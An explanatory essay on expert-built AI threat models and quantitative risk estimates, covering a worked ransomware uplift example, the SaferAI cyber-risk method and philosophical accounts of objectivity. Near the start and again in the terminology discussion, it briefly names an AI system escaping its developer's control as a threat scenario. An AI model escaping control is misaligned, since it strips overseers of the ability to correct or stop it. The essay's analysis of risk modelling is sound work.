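# The Objectivity of Expert-Built AI Threat Models and Risk Estimates

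## How do experts build an AI threat model?

An AI threat model explains how an AI system could lead to serious harm, including who or what would cause the harm, by which steps, and against whom. One might describe a criminal gang that uses a chatbot to improve its ransomware, breaks into a small firm's network and locks the files until the firm pays. Another might describe an AI system that escapes its developer's control. AI companies, the outside groups that test their systems, and governments use threat models to decide what to test for, which safeguards to require and whether a system is fit for release. They increasingly add numerical risk estimates. Few of the harms have happened, so most of these numbers come from asking experts, and how objective the estimates are remains an open question.

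This work produces three things that people often confuse. The threat model is the causal story. An elicited probability is an expert's answer to a question about a single event, such as how often a gang of a given skill gets past a small firm's antivirus software. A risk estimate is a number or range for how likely a harm is and how large it would be, such as an expected loss in dollars per year. Analysts can compute a risk estimate from a threat model, or an expert can judge it directly. A reader can accept one of the three and reject another, for example by agreeing that ransomware gangs work in roughly these steps but thinking the probabilities are far too high.

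Authors use the term "threat modeling" differently. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) calls the whole exercise "risk modeling" and divides it into scenario building and risk estimation. It reserves "threat modeling" for cases where an adversary intends harm, but notes that some sources also include threats without an adversary. The wider sense suits AI better, since an AI system that escapes control may have no human attacker behind it.

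### Who makes them and who uses them

Most leading AI companies publish a safety framework. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) describes the usual practice, in which a company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, tests its models against them and assigns safeguards to each threshold. These thresholds describe what a model can do but don't quantify harm, so nobody can tell from them how much a safeguard reduces the risk or whether the reduction is enough.

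California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to assess "catastrophic risk", which it ties to events that cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. In the European Union, the main instrument is the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which spells out what the AI Act requires of companies whose models pose "systemic risk". *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that signing the code is voluntary, but companies that comply with it are presumed to meet the corresponding duties in the Act. Signatories must combine tests of the model, scenario-based risk modelling, an estimate of harm and monitoring after release, and then decide whether the risk is acceptable. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission can enforce the underlying rules from 2 August 2026.

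Signatories to the Code recognise in its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), that they will often have to adopt "at least the state of the art". But Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the Code does not define the state of the art in risk modelling, and they find no consensus among specialists either. A company therefore has considerable room to decide for itself which method meets the standard.

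The Jackson paper grew out of a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, probabilistic risk modelling and governance. It is mostly a list of unsolved problems, so it is a useful guide to the doubts experts have about their own work. It is only partly an outside view, because two of its authors, Malcolm Murray and Henry Papadatos, also helped to write the most detailed method now available.

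### A toy example

That method's arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand. Suppose a team wants to know what AI adds to one kind of ransomware attack on small firms. The figures in this example are invented.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 20 | 30 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 2 | 3 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Chance of then gaining administrator rights | 0.4 | 0.5 |
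| Chance of then locking the files | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Damage per successful attack | $1 million | $1 million |
| **Expected damage per year** | **$2 million** | **$10.8 million** |

Without AI, the gangs make 20 × 2 = 40 attempts a year. An attempt succeeds only if all three steps succeed, so its chance of success is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.05. Forty attempts therefore produce an average of two successes and $2 million of damage. With AI, there are 30 × 3 = 90 attempts, each with a 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.12 chance of success, for an average of 10.8 successes and $10.8 million of damage. Researchers use "uplift" to mean the increase in ability that a person or group gets from access to an AI system. In this example, uplift multiplies the expected damage by 5.4.

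The left-hand column, down to the damage per attack, is a small threat model. The decimals are the probabilities experts would supply, and the bottom row is the risk estimate.

No single entry changes dramatically. The number of attackers and their rate of attack each rise by half, and the three chances rise by ten to fifteen percentage points. But these entries are multiplied together, so modest changes compound into a large one, and so do mistakes. If the experts had put each of the three chances in the last column ten points higher, the estimate would have been $18.9 million, and if they had put each ten points lower, it would have been $5.4 million. Two panels that differ by 20 points on each chance, which most people would consider a small disagreement, can therefore produce estimates that differ by more than a factor of three.

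### The six steps

Murray and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation SaferAI, do the same thing with many more numbers and much more care. They borrowed most of their method from older industries. Nuclear engineers in particular have worked this way since the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which broke reactor accidents into smaller events, gave each a probability and combined them. The SaferAI method has six steps: choose the scenarios, split each into factors, set a baseline without AI, pick measurable indicators of what an AI system can do, have experts map the indicators to the factors, and combine everything by simulation. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Both papers appeared in December 2025, and the cyber models are the best example of the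 method in use.

To choose scenarios, the team sorted attacks by actor, target and vector (the type of attack). It classified actors on a scale from the research institute RAND, which runs from OC1 (amateur hackers) to OC5 (the top-priority operations of the most capable states). These categories produce about 560 combinations. With help from four cybersecurity experts, the team narrowed them to nine, including amateur phishing, ransomware against small and large firms, sabotage of infrastructure and state espionage.

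Some of this selection rests on data, because the team favoured attacks with a historical record, but the rest is judgement. The team struck out combinations that looked unrealistic and kept only those in which it expected AI to give attackers more than negligible help. If the nine models show that AI helps attackers in most cases, this is therefore weaker evidence about cyberattacks in general than it seems. The team also admits a bias towards familiar attacks, which it thinks is defensible over a twelve-month horizon.

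The team expressed each scenario as a product of four factors, as in the toy example: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. To break down the chance of success, the team used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 tactics, such as initial access or lateral movement (spreading from one machine to others). The model includes a tactic if failing at it would make the whole attack fail.

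An attacker may have several routes to the same goal. If the attacker can try two independent routes, with chances of success of 0.3 and 0.4, the chance that at least one works is 0.3 + 0.4 − (0.3 × 0.4) = 0.58. If trying one rules out the other, experts have to model them as a choice instead.

Modellers have to judge how finely to divide a threat model into questions for experts. Narrow questions are easier to answer and show where AI makes the difference, but an expert who answers a broad question can draw on knowledge of routes that are not in the diagram. Experts who answer narrow questions may also each picture a different attack, so the product of their answers may not describe any coherent attack. Murray and colleagues discuss this trade-off. For simplicity, they also leave out the "leak" term that modellers usually include to account for unlisted routes to success, which effectively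 gives all those routes a probability of zero.

**Setting the baseline** is the step with the most real data, which come from threat intelligence, police and government figures, security vendors' reports and case studies. The data are still poor. Attackers publish little, and mostly about their successes. Victims often keep quiet, and can only report the attacks they notice. Much of the material is two or three years old, which the team considers partly an advantage because criminals made little use of AI then. The working notes for the small-firm ransomware model give a best guess of 50%, with a range of 20% to 90%, for the chance that attackers succeed in running their code on the victim's machines. The notes include a remark that the source material is weak.

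One specialist reviewed each baseline model, and the team usually accepted the corrections. To test whether such review catches errors, the team falsified three of the twelve probabilities in one model and wrote new rationales to match. One change cut the chance of successfully collecting the victim's data from 90% to 25%. The reviewer objected to all three, and Murray and colleagues conclude that the process works as planned. That seems a little generous, because there was only one reviewer and he knew that the scenario might contain planted values. For the 50% figure just mentioned, which the team had raised to 85%, he thought the numbers "probably a little high" and suggested 60%. He moved the estimate in the right direction but did not recover the original number, and the test doesn't show whether that number was right.

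**Picking indicators.** The team next needed something measurable about AI systems and chose benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored tasks. Controlled studies of uplift, in which people attempt a task with and without AI, would be more informative, but they are expensive and go out of date with each new model. The team selected two of about two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them.

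Neither benchmark gives much information about some of the factors in the models. For example, no suitable benchmark existed for social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access. The team used the same two benchmarks for it, assuming that an AI system that does well on them is probably good at social engineering too. Ranking the tasks by difficulty also took some judgement. For Cybench, the team used the fastest human team's time on each task. BountyBench has no dependable measure of that kind, so the team had a language model rank the tasks in several ways, merged the rankings and had an expert check a subset.

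**Mapping indicators to factors.** No data connect a benchmark score to the success of a ransomware gang, so this step relies entirely on judgement. Modellers use expert elicitation, a structured way of getting probabilities and ranges from experts. Its best-known form is the Delphi study, which dates back to work by Dalkey and Helmer in 1963. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) lists the method's principles as repeated rounds, anonymised feedback and controlled interaction. Experts answer alone, see one another's anonymous answers and reasons, and may then revise their own.

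The SaferAI team used a variant called IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), in which experts also talk to each other between rounds. They don't have to agree with the group or change their answers. For each quantity, every expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident they are, from 50% to 100%, that the range contains the true value. This format is meant to curb overconfidence.

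To answer a question, an expert has to imagine an AI system that can solve a particular benchmark task more than nine times out of ten, but no harder task that reliably. The expert then infers what else the system could do and estimates how often a given kind of attacker with full access to it would succeed at a given step. One ransomware model had ten factors and five tasks of rising difficulty per factor, so each expert had to make 50 estimates, each with a range and a rationale, and then do a second round.

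Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine accepted. They call the nine a convenience sample, meaning that the specialists were chosen by willingness and availability and may not represent the profession. Superforecasters, generalists with a strong record on short-term forecasting questions, led an online discussion between rounds. The process takes weeks or months, so the team used it only for the model of ransomware against small firms. For the other eight models, a language model playing five fictional experts supplied the estimates, and one human specialist reviewed them for implausible values.

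Jackson and colleagues are somewhat sceptical of this reliance on elicitation. They see it as partly making up for weak existing tests, which measure performance under simplified conditions, while risk models require information about real attackers and real defences. Experts would have to guess less if the tests were better.

To combine the experts' answers, the analysts fit a curve to each expert's best guess and range for each factor. A computer picks one expert at random, draws one value per factor from that expert's curves, and calculates the resulting annual damage. It repeats this many times to produce a distribution of results, a method called Monte Carlo simulation. In the toy example, the 0.6 might become a curve running from 0.4 to 0.8, and the $10.8 million would become a spread of possible values. Drawing all the values from one expert at a time is sensible because it keeps a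 pessimist's answers together.

The simulation carries the experts' uncertainty and the modellers' assumptions through the multiplication, but adds no knowledge about attackers. For example, the modellers assume that the number of attackers does not depend on the chance of success, although a more reliable crime would presumably attract more criminals. The experts' ranges describe uncertainty about the average, so a rare attack with enormous damage gets too little weight, and Murray and colleagues expect their method to underestimate the total risk in such cases.

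### What the cyber models found

The team reported results for two levels of AI capability. The lower level matches the best systems of October 2025, which solved about 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. The higher level is a system, hypothetical at the time, that can solve every task in both benchmarks.

At the lower level, expected annual damage was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest relative increase for amateur phishing. At the higher level, the estimates were significantly higher still. None of the four factors explained the increase in every scenario. AI mainly raised the chance of success in some scenarios, and the number of attackers or the damage per attack in others. The increase in the toy example can be divided among its factors in the same way. If we take logarithms, so that the multiplied factors add up, the larger number of attackers and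 the extra attempts each account for 24% of the increase, and the better chance of success accounts for 52%.

In two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large firms, the models instead showed less expected damage with the AI of 2025 than without it. This was partly because the language model reasoned that clumsy AI tools would hinder a skilled attacker. It was also partly because the language model tended to return narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline. If a baseline range has a long upper tail, cutting off that tail lowers the average, regardless of how AI is expected to affect the damage. Readers can't separate these two causes from the final figure alone.

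Experts on the human panel disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. Probabilities cannot exceed 1, which may explain some of the contrast. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline they were supposed to start from, apparently without noticing. Another gave the same answer for all five levels of AI ability.

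The models also assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI system's dangerous capabilities and that defenders do not improve their defences in response. Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, though they think the models can help to rank risks and show the direction of change. Eight of the nine models rely on simulated experts, so even the rankings deserve some caution. The underlying threat models are better supported because they draw on a catalogue of what attackers have done.

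### Asking for the number directly

All this takes a lot of work, and a shortcut is to ask experts for their risk estimates directly. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts, did this. Participants reported which of 24 risk domains they had expertise in. For each risk they knew about, they estimated the probability of different severities of harm over the next five years under two scenarios, one of which assumes that companies and governments make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. This method produces a risk estimate without a written threat model. The expert may well have one in mind, but readers cannot learn what it is from the number.

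Suppose an expert estimates that the damage with AI in the toy case will be $6 million a year, while the model gives $10.8 million. Nothing in either procedure shows which is closer to the truth, but the model lets a critic find the source of the disagreement. For example, the expert might expect 30 attackers but think they will rarely manage to lock the files, which the two sides can argue about and perhaps test. The expert's direct estimate, however, can account for things the table leaves out, such as firms improving their backups or more gangs joining in because the attacks are profitable. It can also cover a whole field of risk at once. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues report suggested that many current models may in effect give lower bounds, because the chosen scenarios cover only part of what could go wrong. Lower bounds are acceptable for comparing safeguards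 but are a problem for anyone who wants to show that a system is safe.

Neither figure is an observed frequency, such as attackers gaining administrator rights in 400 of 1,000 recorded break-ins. Someone with good enough records could calculate the toy baseline from such counts, and the real baselines make some use of them. But the column with AI is about criminals using a system that the modellers define by the hardest puzzle it can solve. Criminals may not have used that system yet, so there is no set of past attempts to count.

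A probability of 0.5 in that column is a degree of belief, meaning how strongly someone expects the event given what they know. Touzet and colleagues recommend treating elicited probabilities this way and using Bayesian statistics to revise them as evidence comes in. Degrees of belief can still be better or worse calibrated. A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time, but checking this requires many questions with known outcomes, and there are none for AI catastrophes.

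A small calculation shows how data changes such beliefs. Suppose an expert puts the chance of success at some step at 0.4, about as firmly as if he had seen four successes in ten attempts. Researchers then run a trial in which seven of ten attempts succeed. His revised estimate is (4 + 7) / (10 + 10) = 0.55. A colleague also starts at 0.4, but as firmly as if she had seen a hundred attempts. The same trial moves her only to (40 + 7) / (100 + 10), or about 0.43. Both calculations are correct, and with enough further trials the two estimates would converge. Such trials are costly but feasible for some steps in a ransomware attack, but Murray and colleagues note that nobody can run a realistic trial of a top-tier state operation against an espionage target.

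## What does it mean to call a risk estimate objective?

When nobody can run such a trial, people have to decide whether to rely on a risk estimate without seeing it tested. Someone who calls the estimate "objective" is asking them to rely on it. In *The Irreducible Complexity of Objectivity*, the philosopher Heather Douglas (2004) argues that anyone who calls a claim objective endorses it and asks others to trust it too. Without grounds for that trust, the request would be mere persuasion, so Douglas asks what a sceptic could check before agreeing to it.

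The $10.8 million figure in the toy ransomware model would look the same if someone had guessed it, so you can't tell from the number alone whether the estimate is objective. Douglas therefore looks at the process that produced a claim, and excludes any meaning of "objective" that people could not apply in practice. This excludes, for example, calling an estimate objective because it matches the true probability of a catastrophe, whatever any human thinks. A sceptic could not check the match, because nobody knows the true probability.

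This leaves eight meanings, which Douglas groups by the kind of process the sceptic has to examine.

| Process to examine | Sense | When a result is objective in this sense |
|---|---|---|
| Dealings with the world | Manipulable | People can reliably use it as a tool to do other things |
| | Convergent | It keeps appearing when people approach it by independent routes |
| One person's reasoning | Detached | The person did not let wishes take the place of evidence |
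| | Value-free | No values entered the reasoning at all |
| | Value-neutral | The person took a balanced position among contested values |
| Social processes | Procedural | Anyone who followed the process would get it |
| | Concordant | Competent people agree on it when simply asked |
| | Interactive | It came through open argument among people who could criticise it |

People who use the word "objective" usually have several of these senses in mind. Electrons are the standard example of manipulable objectivity, because scientists use them to make images of other things and so don't doubt that they exist. A threat model could gain a little of this objectivity if defenders used it as a tool, by blocking a step that is essential in the model and finding that the attacks then fail. It is hard to see how anyone could use a probability of catastrophe this way.

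Douglas would drop the value-free sense of objectivity, because researchers cannot decide how much evidence is enough without weighing the harm each kind of mistake would cause. Value-neutrality is a more modest sense and sometimes useful. Douglas thinks a scientific panel meant this in 2001 when it called the US Environmental Protection Agency's summary of research on dioxin, a toxic pollutant, "generally objective".

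Procedural, interactive and convergent objectivity matter most for risk estimates, since a team can get more of each by changing how it works.

### The same result from anyone

The label "procedural objectivity" comes from the historian Allan Megill. *Trust in Numbers* (1995), by the historian Theodore Porter, traces the spread of rule-bound calculation through accounting, engineering and government offices. On Douglas's reading of Porter, fixed rules let officials extend their power to people who do not know them, and give those people some reason to trust them. *Let's Not Talk About Objectivity* (2015), by the philosopher Ian Hacking, simplifies Porter's history further, to the claim that people turn to numbers when they cannot trust one another, and adds that they then have to decide whose numbers to trust.

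A sceptic can check for procedural objectivity by looking for steps where the answer depends on who does the work. Marking a multiple-choice exam has no such steps once the answer key exists, so any two markers will give a paper the same score. Marking an essay has many, although a detailed marking scheme reduces their number.

The exam also shows how this kind of objectivity fails. If the key contains a wrong answer, all the markers will make the same mistake and agree perfectly. Somebody also chose the questions and the pass mark, and a clever answer that isn't in the key gets no marks. Porter thought quantification imposes order partly because it lets people leave out whatever is difficult or obscure. Douglas concludes that rules can remove individual quirks but not values, because whoever writes the rules puts values into them.

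In the toy model, anyone who multiplies the entries in the right-hand column gets $10.8 million. The multiplication is procedurally objective, but that doesn't make the entries objective. The SaferAI team decided to give routes outside the diagram a probability of zero, which is the kind of rule Douglas worries about. Every team that followed it would leave out the same attacks, and their agreement would not reveal the omission. Sprenger (2017), in *The Objectivity of Subjective Bayesianism*, similarly complains that standard cut-offs for statistical significance have encouraged researchers to apply tests mindlessly and to suppress valuable findings that miss the cut-off.

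### Argument that can change the answer

Interactive objectivity goes back to the philosopher Helen Longino, who argued in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) that a method of inquiry is objective to the degree that it permits "transformative criticism". This is criticism that can change the result, and even the assumptions that everyone took for granted. Longino gave four conditions for such criticism.

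- **Avenues for criticism.** Critics need recognised places to object, such as journals, conferences or review panels. Outsiders have none if a company keeps its risk estimate in a private file.
- **Shared standards.** Authors and critics have to agree on what counts as a good objection. If a critic thinks that a 0.6 in the model is too high and the expert replies only that it feels right, they have no common standard to settle the matter.
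- **Responsiveness to criticism.** Good objections have to make a difference over time. A panel that listens politely and never changes a figure fails this condition.
- **Equality of intellectual authority.** An objection from a qualified person should count on its merits, whatever the person's rank or employer.

Jury deliberation is an everyday example of interactive objectivity. Courts make jurors discuss the case before they vote, so a juror who noticed that a witness could not have seen the street from the window can change the other eleven votes. A record of who objected, what they objected to and what changed as a result is therefore much stronger evidence of interactive objectivity than a list of who attended.

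Argument does not correct mistakes that all the participants share. According to Douglas, people need some competence and some common standards to argue at all, but very high and uniform entry requirements make the group less diverse and a common bias more likely to go unnoticed. In her view, no rule removes this tension.

Hacking tells a story about who counts as competent. Some colleagues in Cambridge were trying to find out where a particular kind of eel bred. An old countrywoman in Hacking's village, who had grown up in poverty on the Essex marshes, said she knew exactly where. The experts thought this was a good joke until Hacking drove her and two of them to the spot, where they saw a mass of baby eels. Hacking considers objectivity irrelevant to the story, but it seems to me that it illustrates why Longino's fourth condition matters. It also illustrates why the condition is difficult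 to apply, since the experts did not consider her qualified.

Inkeri Koskinen's *Where is the epistemic community?* discusses the limits of social accounts of objectivity when researchers work with people outside academia, where it can be hard to say which community's criticism should count. AI risk has the same difficulty. A ransomware estimate could concern security engineers, AI researchers, forecasters, police officers and the owners of small firms, who do not share a discipline or a journal.

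### Independent evidence

On convergent objectivity, Douglas cites the philosopher Peter Kosso, who examined in 1989 what makes pieces of evidence independent. A birdwatcher who identifies a bird by its colouring and then hears the right song has better grounds than one who has only looked twice, because poor light can distort the colours but not the song. A sceptic would therefore ask whether one mistake could have produced both results.

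Douglas uses thermometers to show when two measurements aren't independent. If a formula converts a Celsius reading into a Fahrenheit one, the match between them is no further evidence that the thermometer is reliable. An infrared scan works differently, so if it gives roughly the same temperature, the thermometer is probably reliable. An expert who puts the chance of some harm at 10% over five years and later, in answer to another question, at about 2% a year has given the same judgement on two scales, so the second answer is no further evidence for the first.

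Convergence can mislead when the methods share a hidden source of error or agree by coincidence. Suppose insurance claims and police reports both show ransomware losses doubling in the year criminals adopt an AI tool. If the insurers and the police both took their figures from one security company, its mistakes would appear in both. If they collected their own figures, the match looks much more convincing, but the insurers may have sold more policies while the police made it easier to report a crime. In that case the two increases have separate causes and neither is evidence about AI.

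### Agreement is not convergence

If a hundred experts in a survey each put the chance of some harm near 10%, the survey shows concordance, meaning that competent people gave similar answers. It doesn't establish convergence, which is agreement between separate sources of evidence. If all hundred experts relied on the same two reports, they had at most two sources of evidence between them. A single researcher can find convergence by comparing break-in records with a controlled trial, without asking anyone else's opinion.

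Concordance is still worth something because one person's eccentric view cannot produce it. Douglas thinks agreement is more impressive when no procedure steers people towards it, since they had more opportunities to disagree. How much concordance is worth depends on how far the experts' judgements overlap. The SaferAI experts were all supposed to start from the same baseline figures, so the method probably accounts for some of their agreement. A group can also share an illusion, or a value that leads all its members to disregard the same thing.

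In a Delphi study, unlike a simple poll, experts exchange reasons, which may give the study some interactive objectivity. But after the first round the experts have seen one another's answers, so if their estimates move closer together, a reader can't treat the final figures as independent judgements. An organiser who wants to claim both interactive objectivity and independent judgements would have to publish the first-round answers as well as the final ones.

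### Why one kind does not guarantee another

All eight senses come in degrees. Methods can be more or less independent, a panel more or less diverse, and a set of instructions more or less complete. A team that writes down how to choose a baseline but not how to choose the experts gains some procedural objectivity, but a second team following those instructions could still get a different answer.

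Douglas counts 42 ways in which a sense of objectivity from one group might reduce to a sense from another, and works through the most plausible, none of which succeeds. Detachment does not guarantee convergence, because a researcher with no stake in the result can still copy a number wrongly or trust a faulty instrument. Strict procedures may make values easier to see, but they do not guarantee that the values are neutral. The senses are still loosely connected. For example, people who work on related problems and criticise one another's results are more likely to notice that two apparently separate methods share a flaw.

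A risk estimate can therefore be objective in one sense but not in another. A company could publish instructions so exact that any analyst would reproduce its figure, yet exclude critics and rely on a single source of data. Another could hold a public debate over a number that no data support. Both could call their estimates objective with some justification, so a reader could not tell from the word alone which kind of objectivity an estimate had.

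### Should people stop using the word?

Hacking would tell both companies to stop using the word "objective". He calls it an elevator word because it takes speakers up from a question about the world to a question about statements. "Can we trust medical research when drug companies pay for it?" is a good ground-level question, and asking whether the research is objective doesn't help answer it. On his view, to call someone objective is to deny that they have some particular vice, such as ignoring criticism or letting their interests interfere, rather than to credit them with a virtue. The vice varies from case to case.

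One of Hacking's examples is a 2006 study in *The Lancet* which estimated that the invasion of Iraq had led to over 600,000 deaths. Critics accused the researchers of lacking objectivity, and the journal's editor, Richard Horton, openly opposed the war. Hacking thinks the accusation was useless. The lead author, Gilbert Burnham, answered many questions from the public, mostly about the statistics, and Hacking thinks this was the right way to argue about the estimate. *Hacking quote identified* (Zeitlyn, 2025) traces a short version of this advice to a 2010 conference talk by Hacking: "look at the numbers, their authors, their methods, their interests".

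This is good advice for anyone reading an AI risk estimate. They can ask where a 50% chance of running malicious code came from instead of whether it is objective. They can also ask why only nine of the 43 specialists agreed to take part, and whether the company that pays for an estimate would prefer a low one. But Douglas's defenders can accept nearly all of this. Her senses of objectivity are already instructions about where to look, and Hacking's list of vices is close to a list of their opposites. Someone who has to read estimates from twenty companies also needs a way to notice that the same question keeps coming up. Otherwise they would have to work out again for each estimate that agreement among colleagues is not independent evidence.

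Matthew Brown objects to this grouping in *Is Science Really Value Free and Objective?* Honesty and kindness often go together, he argues, but nobody concludes that they are two forms of one virtue. He suspects that "objective" is an empty term of praise for various good ways of doing science, and that it still suggests the discredited ideal of value-free science. Brown also considers Jack Wright's 2018 proposal that the different senses share a core, on which a claim is objective to the extent that its makers have set aside features of their situation in a way that serves a goal. Brown replies that the goal may be a bad one. If chemical companies redefined the purpose of safety research as freedom from burdensome regulation, then ignoring people's health would count as objective. An AI company that wanted a quick release could redefine the purpose of its own safety research in the same way.

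This objection does not apply to Douglas's account, because she does not claim that the senses of "objective" share a common core. Her account is more open to the objection that, without a common core, there is no reason to use one word for all of them. The best answer is probably that regulators, companies and journalists will keep calling estimates objective whatever philosophers recommend, and a reader who knows the different senses can ask which one they mean.

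Brown wants to replace objectivity with scientific integrity, meaning sensitivity to the choices that arise in research, responsibility for their consequences, and humility about one's limits. Murray and colleagues do fairly well by this standard, since they are candid about the limits of their results. Their candor is a reason to trust them as authors, but it gives a reader little help in judging their numbers. The reviewer who faced the falsified ransomware figures may have had perfect integrity when he suggested 60%, and a second honest reviewer might have suggested 40%. Brown could say that this is a matter of competence, which he treats separately. But someone checking the reviewers' competence would have to compare their answers, hear objections to them or look for other evidence, and these are the checks on Douglas's list.

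Statisticians have had the same dispute. In *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics*, Gelman and Hennig (2017) propose replacing "objectivity" with several more specific qualities, including transparency, consensus, impartiality and correspondence to observable reality. A team can make its estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe quite transparent, but showing that the estimate corresponds to observable reality is much harder because the event has not happened.

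### Which mistakes has the process prevented?

*Defending a Risk Account of Scientific Objectivity* (Koskinen, 2018) keeps the word "objective" and explains what its different meanings have in common. On this account, people who call something objective are saying that they rely on it, and that others should too, because the process has averted important epistemic risks that arise from human imperfection. An epistemic risk is the risk of getting something wrong, not the risk of harm that the experts are estimating. *Objectivity in contexts* (Koskinen, 2020) accepts that reducing these risks is often enough. It uses "rely" rather than "trust" because a method can disappoint us but cannot betray our trust as a person can.

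Koskinen's account of objectivity leaves out simple slips in reasoning and ignorance that is easy to cure. The SaferAI expert who gave a figure at a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing, made a mistake of this sort, which someone could have corrected by pointing it out. It would be more serious if all nine volunteers pictured the same kind of gang because they had all worked for the same kind of client. None of them would notice, and replacing one with another from the same background would not help. Koskinen argues that procedures that make researchers interchangeable protect against individual quirks but not against a bias that the whole community shares.

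A team that calls its risk estimate objective should name the mistake it was worried about and explain how its process guards against it. If it was worried that one expert is unusually pessimistic, it can add experts or set fixed rules for combining their answers. But adding more cybersecurity specialists won't help if they overrate AI as a group, even though the larger panel will make the estimate look more solid.

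Koskinen does not claim that the account can settle which epistemic risks are important or which precautions work, and researchers will disagree about both. A company might sincerely regard the experts' individual quirks as the main danger, while its critics consider the company's influence over those experts far worse. The account therefore complements Douglas's. Koskinen asks generally what could have gone wrong, and Douglas's senses of objectivity describe particular answers in enough detail to be checked. Burch and Furman (2019), who endorse Koskinen's view, had to adapt it before applying it to law, and it will likely need adapting for AI risk too.

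### Is a coherent probability enough?

Some Bayesians would question whether an elicited probability needs any of this. They argue that if a probability is a degree of belief, it only has to be coherent, meaning that it and the person's other degrees of belief together obey the laws of probability. An expert is incoherent if they give a gang a 0.6 chance of getting into a network but a 0.7 chance of getting in and then gaining administrator rights, because doing both can't be more likely than getting in. In the most radical version of this view, as de Canson describes it, people ought to be logically omniscient, and no other norm applies to what they believe.

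This is a problem for risk estimates because one expert can put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 in 10 and another at 1 in 10,000, and both can be coherent. A long record of scored forecasts might show whom to believe, but nobody has one for catastrophes. The experts can fairly reply, as a radical subjectivist would, that they were only reporting their own beliefs, but that doesn't help a government that has to choose a safeguard for everyone. Anyone who recommends one of these numbers to others is making the appeal that Douglas describes, and those people are entitled to ask what supports it.

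Bayesians have traditionally answered that experts will come to agree as they receive more evidence. Theorems support this for two experts who rule out the same possibilities at the start and then receive the same evidence. Sprenger, who defends subjective Bayesianism, does not think the theorems are enough, because they establish agreement only in the limit and put no bound on how long it takes.

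Experts' estimates can converge slowly. The two experts who both started at 0.4, one much more firmly than the other, were at 0.55 and 0.43 after ten trials. If attempts continue to succeed 70% of the time, they will be at 0.67 and 0.55 after a hundred trials, which is just as far apart. They need about a thousand trials to get within two and a half percentage points of each other. A survey taken before the trials would have shown that they agreed exactly, but not that one held the estimate much more firmly.

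Sprenger's better argument is that Bayesian methods make people state their assumptions where critics can see them. His example is a dispute about precognition. In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem reported nine experiments in which people seemed to respond to events that had not yet happened, for instance by preferring a picture that a computer would later select at random. Eight of the nine gave statistically significant results. To reanalyse the data, Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and colleagues had to state in advance how large they expected the effect to be if it existed. They did this with a prior, a probability distribution that represents belief before seeing the data. Their prior gave a 6% chance to effects larger than 10, on a scale where typical effects in psychology are around 0.25.

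Bem and colleagues objected that this was absurd, and proposed a prior that put 90% of its probability on effect sizes between −0.5 and 0.5. In the first experiment, the results were 1.64 times as probable with precognition as without it under the critics' prior, and 4.94 times as probable under Bem's. The two sides did not agree, but each could see what the other had assumed about effect sizes and use evidence from published psychology to dispute it. Sprenger counts this as a gain in interactive objectivity, which seems right. Experts who write down a range and a rationale for each probability in a threat model give their critics the same opportunity.

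Wagenmakers and colleagues also varied the width of their prior, and only one of the nine experiments gave stable support for precognition. Sprenger regards such robustness checks as a form of convergent objectivity. That stretches the term, because every run uses the same data and most of the same assumptions. In the toy ransomware model, if all three chances in the column with AI are ten points too high or too low, the expected damage changes a great deal but stays well above the figure without AI. The finding that AI increases the expected damage is therefore robust to errors of that size, but the size of the increase is not. All these calculations also assume 30 attackers who follow the same three steps, and varying the probabilities can't show whether that assumption is wrong.

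## Would another team using the same method get the same result?

Varying the numbers in a finished model doesn't show what a second team would have built. Suppose a second team used Murray and colleagues' six-step method to estimate from scratch what AI adds to ransomware attacks on small firms. If its answer matched the first team's, the method would have a good deal of procedural objectivity.

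Given the same expert answers, a second team's simulation would produce almost the same spread of damages. The method also fixes the form of each question and the order in which experts estimate and discuss. But the second team would have to decide for itself which attacks to model, how many steps to divide them into, which benchmarks to use, whom to invite and how to phrase the questions. Jackson and colleagues find no objective criterion for when a set of scenarios is large enough, and no consensus on whether to draw a model as a fault tree, an event tree, a Bayesian network or something else. If two groups choose different kinds of model, their outputs are difficult to compare.

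### Adding a step

The toy ransomware model shows how much one of these choices can matter. With AI, an attempt had a 0.12 chance of success and the expected damage was $10.8 million a year. The model ends when the gang locks the files. A second team might add a fourth step, with a 0.5 chance that the backups fail, because a firm with working backups can restore its files and lose very little. The chance of success would then fall to 0.06 and the expected damage to $5.4 million a year, even though both teams followed the method and agree on every number their models share.

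The extra step's effect on uplift depends on how often backups fail without AI. If they fail half the time without it too, the baseline also halves, to $1 million, and AI still multiplies the damage by 5.4. If AI helps gangs find and delete backups, so that the chance of failure is 0.5 with AI but only 0.25 without it, the baseline falls to $0.5 million and AI multiplies the damage by 10.8. In that case, the extra step doubles the estimated uplift even though it halves the estimated damage with AI.

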